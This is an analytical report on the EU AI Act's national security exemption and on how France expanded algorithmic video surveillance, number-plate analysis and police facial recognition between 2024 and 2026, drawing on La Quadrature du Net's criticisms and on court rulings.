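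The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that it is wrong to treat an exception as permission, because constitutions and many national laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight under these laws mostly begins after a violation. Van Brakel added that public-sector AI often affects vulnerable people who cannot easily complain or do not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.

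Ekker is right about the law, but the conclusion about practical effect does not follow. For live facial recognition, the AI Act mainly adds checks before use: authorisation, an impact assessment and registration. Article 2(3) removes these checks. A constitution may make up for this if national law requires a similar check in advance. Otherwise, people have to discover secret surveillance before they can challenge it.

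### A demonstration under two labels

Suppose the demonstration outside the railway station in the earlier example is a march of several thousand people against a new motorway. The police use live facial recognition to look for past troublemakers, and at first they describe this as policing.

On that basis the plan is illegal, because a general search for troublemakers serves none of the three permitted aims. Body cameras would not avoid the ban, because the Commission considers filming remote when cameras capable of identification record a march without targeting anyone. The police could look for a particular person suspected of a listed crime, if national law allowed it and they had authorisation.

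They could do more without identifying anyone. The bans do not cover software that measures crowd density or the general noise level. Article 5 normally allows even software that detects angry faces, because its ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. The Act classes such software as high-risk if it infers the emotions of individuals.

The government then says the march threatens national security and gives the operation to its intelligence service. If protecting national security is the true and only purpose, the duties change as follows.

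| Duty or limit | Policing | Exclusively national security |
|---|---|---|
| National law permitting live identification | The Act requires it | The Act does not require it; constitutional or human rights law may |
| A permitted aim and a specific target | Yes | No |
| Authorisation by a court or independent authority | Yes, within 24 hours in an emergency | Not under the Act |
| Impact assessment, registration and notice of each use | Yes, with registration in the closed section | No |
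| Limits on searching the recordings later | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not under the Act |
| EU data protection law | Yes | Disputed; yes in Vogiatzoglou's view if police or companies collected the data |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Yes | Yes |

But if officers use the same matches to arrest someone for breaking a window, that use is law enforcement and the Act applies. A supplier could avoid the Act's standards only by developing a separate product for national security alone. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find this profitable, and thinks the exemption may prove more of a power play than a practical tool.

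A demonstrator could contest the national security label in a national court, as could an association such as LQDN where national law gives it standing. The court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. The government would then have to explain why a motorway protest could seriously destabilise the country, as the Court's definition requires. The supervisory authority for police AI, normally the data protection authority, could investigate whether the purpose was really national security. The Commission could also bring proceedings against the state.

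All of them would first need to know about the operation. Since 2026 the Act has allowed public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain documents through the supervisory authority, but only documents produced under the Act, and an exempt operation does not have to produce any. The government therefore decides first that an operation is exempt, and a challenger may have little evidence to dispute this.

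Maggiore and colleagues wrote that protests could now be "freely targeted" with AI surveillance if the police have national security concerns. This is legally wrong because a concern is not enough. National security must be the exclusive purpose, and the threat must be of the kind the Court described. The Act still covers ordinary public order work, and other laws apply whether or not the Act does. The claim is more convincing as a warning about what a government could do in secret, since the Act would not require an intelligence service to seek permission before scanning a protest or to tell the protesters afterwards.

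## What France has done with the room left to it, 2024 to 2026

Since the EU adopted the AI Act in May 2024, France has expanded police surveillance mainly through national laws on techniques that the Act barely regulates. It has passed no law permitting live facial recognition, so French police cannot use the exceptions in Article 5. There is no public evidence that France has relied on Article 2(3) for any particular system; the closest thing to it is a 2026 law on number-plate data. However, the Act would not require an intelligence service to disclose that it had relied on Article 2(3).

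### The camera software trial

France legalised algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) for the Paris Olympics, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. Article 10 of the Olympics law of 19 May 2023 allowed a trial of software that analyses footage from public cameras and drones in real time and alerts staff to certain events. According to Tréguer, these include falls, fires, crowd movements and vehicles going the wrong way.

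The trial excludes facial recognition. According to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that repeats the law's provisions, the software may not process biometric data or connect automatically to other personal data, and an alert alone cannot justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld the trial in decision 2023-850 DC of 17 May, with reservations that specify how the authorities must read the law.

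On these terms, the AI Act barely regulates the trial. The software does not compare people with a database, so the rules on remote biometric identification do not apply, and detecting a fire or a fall is not among the police uses that the Act lists as high-risk. France therefore needs neither the national security exemption nor a law enforcement exception for the trial. LQDN disputes the premise, because it believes such software often processes biometric data.

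The trial was due to end in March 2025. In late 2024 an official committee published an evaluation that raised doubts about how well the software worked, and La Quadrature du Net describes the evaluation as largely negative. The government still sought to extend the trial until 2027 through a transport security bill.

The Conseil constitutionnel struck down the extension on 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC. Article 45 of the French constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link to the bill as first introduced, and the Conseil found none here, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a brief on another law. The ruling concerned only procedure, so the government could propose the extension again in a related bill.

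It did so within months, in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. A deputy who reported on the bill in the Assemblée nationale said experience from the 2024 Games showed that time had run short, particularly for AVS. That is a reason to prepare earlier for the next Games, but it does not explain why the extension ran only to 2027, well before the Games it was meant to serve. The Sénat adopted the final text, *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026), on 5 February 2026.

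### From events to permanent sites

Less than six months later, parliament extended the trial again, in a broad law on public order known as RIPOST. The law also toughens penalties for unauthorised raves and street racing stunts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). On 14 August 2026, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law. It struck down several provisions, but not the extension of the camera software trial. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), published in September, identifies the extension as Article 50 of the final law.

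The bill that parliament passed in July, the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), sets the trial to end on 31 December 2030, so it now covers the Winter Games. The stated purpose is to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people.

The more important change is that the trial is no longer limited to events such as matches, concerts and festivals, their surroundings and the transport serving them. The new law adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to these risks, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify. In September LQDN wrote that the list was still unknown and could affect any French town.

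LQDN also argues that the authorities interpret the risks very broadly, and cites their use of the software at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. These are not the best examples, since terrorists have attacked both a concert hall and a football stadium in France. The objection has more force for permanent sites, because the justification for using the software there does not expire at the end of an event.

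The bill set different time limits for different places:

- one month for events, renewable if the conditions still hold;
- the length of the camera system's own permit for permanently exposed sites;
- up to three months, renewable, for sites exposed because of exceptional circumstances.

The authorities must suspend an authorisation once its conditions are no longer met. LQDN mentions only the three-month limit and warns that repeated renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. The bill exempted permanently exposed sites from the three-month limit. LQDN may have simplified the rules, or the August ruling may have changed them.

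Preventing terrorism can be a national security purpose, but this law also covers other serious harm to people, and it sends the alerts to the security services responsible for a site. That is ordinary public protection, so a general claim that the trial falls under Article 2(3) would be hard to defend. France doesn't need to make that claim while the Act requires so little of this software.

Paul Midy, a deputy in President Macron's camp, proposed an amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets, but a joint committee of the two chambers of Parliament removed it. LQDN says that many shops use such software, although the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found it illegal.

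### Number plates and the intelligence services

RIPOST also expands the use of cameras that read number plates. According to La Quadrature du Net, Articles 44 and 45 extend data storage to one year, allow searches of past journeys outside judicial investigations, make it easier to use cameras in towns and car parks, and let intelligence services analyse vehicle movements by algorithm. Intelligence Online's *La loi RIPOST ouvre un accès à la surveillance des véhicules* (2026) describes the result as a new intelligence technique in all but name.

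This is the measure most likely to involve the national security exemption. If a service analyses journeys exclusively to find a terrorist cell, and the software counts as AI, Article 2(3) exempts that use from the Act, even if the same software would be high-risk when used by the police.

But French intelligence services also work on matters that EU law does not count as national security. LQDN's activity report for 2025 notes that a law on drug trafficking expanded their powers that year. The Court of Justice distinguishes serious crime from threats to national security, so a service that used the number-plate software against drug traffickers could not rely on Article 2(3) for that use. French law gives the services the power in both cases, so the distinction would matter only if someone outside the service could establish what each search was for.

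### Live facial recognition: a plan without a law

In May 2025 Gérald Darmanin, then justice minister, proposed legalising real-time facial recognition. His office told the news agency AFP that a working group would "create a legal framework" for it. Darmanin, who had opposed the technology in 2022, now presented it as a way to reduce crime drastically. He also said that passengers took an hour and a half to get through Roissy airport but ten minutes in Dubai, which had facial recognition. A few days later Bruno Retailleau, the interior minister, called for "highly regulated" live use in criminal investigations.

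In an essay LQDN published on 4 September 2025, Tréguer connects the plan to the AI Act, arguing that France secured exceptions in Brussels for the police and then set about using them at home. He traces the ambition to 2019, when Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, wanted trials of facial recognition so that French manufacturers could make progress. O conceded before the 2022 election that the political conditions were not right, and the government turned to forms of AVS that it considered less sensitive.

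The sequence of events makes Tréguer's argument plausible but does not prove that there was a single plan. Ministers had their own reasons to raise the subject in 2025, and Tréguer himself describes Darmanin and Retailleau as rivals for right-wing voters. The legal connection is firmer, because the Act left each state to decide whether to permit live use for the listed aims, and Darmanin's working group was meant to prepare the kind of national law needed to permit it.

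France still had no such law in the autumn of 2026. Tréguer writes that French police may use facial recognition only after the fact, in judicial investigations, and only on the criminal records database known as TAJ, which contains nearly 10 million photographs of faces. An article put online by the magazine La Brèche in November 2026 also states that real-time facial recognition is illegal in France. Retailleau's proposal would need a law enforcement exception under Article 5, with its conditions on targets and authorisation. Using live recognition to shorten airport queues, however, would serve none of the aims for which Article 5 lets the police use it.

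### Police phones and protest videos

French police practice has gone beyond what French law allows. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) reports on an investigation by Disclose into NEO, the smartphone that the interior ministry issues to all police officers and gendarmes. An officer can photograph someone in the street and search TAJ with the picture. Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry chef, told Disclose that police in Marseille did this to him in April 2025 without asking for his papers.

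According to La Brèche, facial recognition searches of TAJ rose from 375,000 in 2019 to almost a million in 2024, or about 2,700 a day. These figures show that the technique has become routine, but they include lawful searches in investigations, so they don't measure how often officers misuse their phones.

The CNIL has begun inspections of NEO. Laurent Nuñez, by then interior minister, responded to the Disclose investigation by noting that such use of facial recognition is illegal. The ministry told La Brèche that officers may use facial recognition on TAJ "in deferred time" and that it regularly reminds them of the rules, which implies that individual officers are at fault. Ariane Lavrilleux, the Disclose journalist behind the investigation, sees a policy of making the practice a fait accompli, since the ministry itself supplied the tool.

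A search is hard to call "deferred" when the person is still standing in front of the officer, and the Commission's guidelines would not normally treat it as delayed. However, the Act's ban concerns identification at a distance, and holding a phone up to one person during an identity check may not count. If it does, the search is banned, because France has no law permitting live use. Otherwise, French law and EU data protection law still restrict it. Officers checking identities in the street could not plausibly claim an exclusively national security purpose.

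Facial recognition became an issue again in October 2026, when a movement against the cost of living joined protests that had begun in secondary schools. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) describes the footage available to the police from street and shop cameras, drones and thousands of videos that protesters posted. Officers can search the TAJ database for a face from this footage. LQDN points out that the database can include people who were taken to a police station but never prosecuted, and considers the legal basis for the searches "very contestable".

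According to LQDN, Darmanin then announced that facial recognition would be used to identify participants in the movement. If the police search recorded footage for people suspected of an offence, that is law enforcement, so the Act still applies, but with lighter rules than for live identification. French law allows the technique only in judicial investigations, so the police would exceed it if they tried to identify people merely for taking part. LQDN's short account does not make clear which use Darmanin meant.

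### Data protection law as a shield

LQDN relies on EU law when it can. In its *Note sur l’article 9 de la proposition de loi*, submitted to deputies in late 2024, it asked them to delete an article of the transport security bill. The article, which was separate from the extension of the AVS trial, would have let the security services of the SNCF (the national railway) and the RATP (the Paris transport operator) use software to find and export footage that investigators had requested. The bill described this as software for "non-biometric" data.

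LQDN called that a contradiction. The Law Enforcement Directive defines biometric data as data produced by specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows that person to be uniquely identified. LQDN argues that unique identification does not require a name, only singling someone out on camera, for instance by following the same build, walk and clothes from one camera to the next. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took a similar view in guidelines that treat recognising a returning visitor by physical characteristics as biometric identification.

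Even software that looks for abandoned luggage can raise the problem. It has to detect when a person moves away from a bag, then follow that person to see whether they come back. LQDN has complained to the CNIL about such a project in Paris and Marseille.

If the data are biometric, the directive's strict necessity test applies. In Case C-205/21, the Court of Justice held in January 2023 that this test requires a particularly rigorous assessment. The authorities must show that they could not reasonably achieve the aim as effectively by less intrusive means. LQDN concluded that the bill did not meet this standard and that France risked a ruling against it.

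The argument is strong for software that follows people by their build or walk, but less certain for clothes alone, because the Board's example concerns physical characteristics and LQDN has to extend it to cover a shirt or a bag. A report in the Assemblée nationale states that investigators may already use software to analyse recorded footage in criminal cases, under the CNIL's supervision.

LQDN's best example also helps the other side. LQDN quotes a government inspection report on Briefcam, which describes the search for an attacker on a scooter whom the cameras had filmed too poorly to identify. Investigators used the program to search hundreds of hours of footage for the attacker's distinctive two-coloured T-shirt, and found a man wearing one almost ten days after the attack. This shows that clothing can be enough to single a person out. But the inspectors considered the search indispensable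 to the arrest, which is roughly what a government would have to prove to show strict necessity.

The note relies entirely on older law and never mentions the AI Act, so it does not contradict LQDN's view that the Act permits nearly everything. But it counts against any broader claim that EU law leaves the police unrestrained. If LQDN is right about biometric data, much of the AVS that the Act allows is already illegal in France.

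### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU postponed safeguards for police AI while France was extending its camera trial. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (2026), attributes the new timetable mainly to delays to technical standards and to the national bodies that were supposed to supervise compliance. It describes the changes as simplification that does not lower the level of protection.

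This is only partly convincing for police systems. The duties on high-risk AI, including the authorisation rule for identifying suspects from recordings, were delayed to December 2027. Without the delay, they would have applied to new police systems from 2 August 2026, two months before the October protests.

The delay affects the existing TAJ searches less, because the original Act already gave older public systems until August 2030 to comply. It matters more for new purchases. A system that the police put into service in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start, but it now counts as an older system and normally doesn't have to comply until 2030.

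Two smaller changes also affect the police. Organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it sufficiently, but they must take measures to support that understanding. Users of high-risk systems, as well as their makers, may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The recital refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, so this permission appears to cover police forces.

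The amendments left the national security exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged.

LQDN had signed an open letter against reopening the Act, and its activity report describes the drive for "simplification" as a pretext for deregulation. LQDN has a low opinion of the Act, but an opponent of police AI can consider the safeguards inadequate and still not want them delayed.

### The demand for a ban

LQDN wants an "outright ban" on facial recognition, rather than improvements to the legal framework or the design of the technology. On 2 November 2026, it responded to Darmanin's announcement about the protests by republishing part of a guide from March, which explains this position, as *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026). In the text, LQDN also opposes the technology's technical and commercial development, which the AI Act permits even for live systems that the police are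 rarely allowed to use.

LQDN argues partly from history, placing facial recognition in a line of French techniques for identifying people by their bodies, from the measurements that the Paris police official Alphonse Bertillon introduced in 1883 to the identity booklets imposed on travelling people from 1912. The Vichy government later introduced identity cards for the general population. In LQDN's view, facial recognition goes further because it turns the face into a permanent identifier that the state can read without a person's knowledge.

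This is why greater accuracy would not satisfy LQDN. Tréguer quotes a gendarmerie colonel who wrote in 2019 that unbiased algorithms could end the controversy over racial profiling, because identity checks would become "permanent and universal". The colonel saw this as an advantage, but LQDN sees it as the main danger, which grows as the software improves.

The case for a ban is weaker against narrow uses, such as a court-approved search for a kidnapped child, where the benefit is clear and the target is one person. LQDN's answer depends on its prediction that narrow uses will expand. Recent French experience gives this some support: searches of TAJ have nearly tripled in five years, officers have used their phones beyond what the ministry says is legal, and parliament has twice extended a camera trial that was due to end in 2025. LQDN applies the same reasoning to uses that people choose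 for themselves, such as unlocking a phone or passing through an airport gate, which it considers unnecessary and likely to open the way to other uses.
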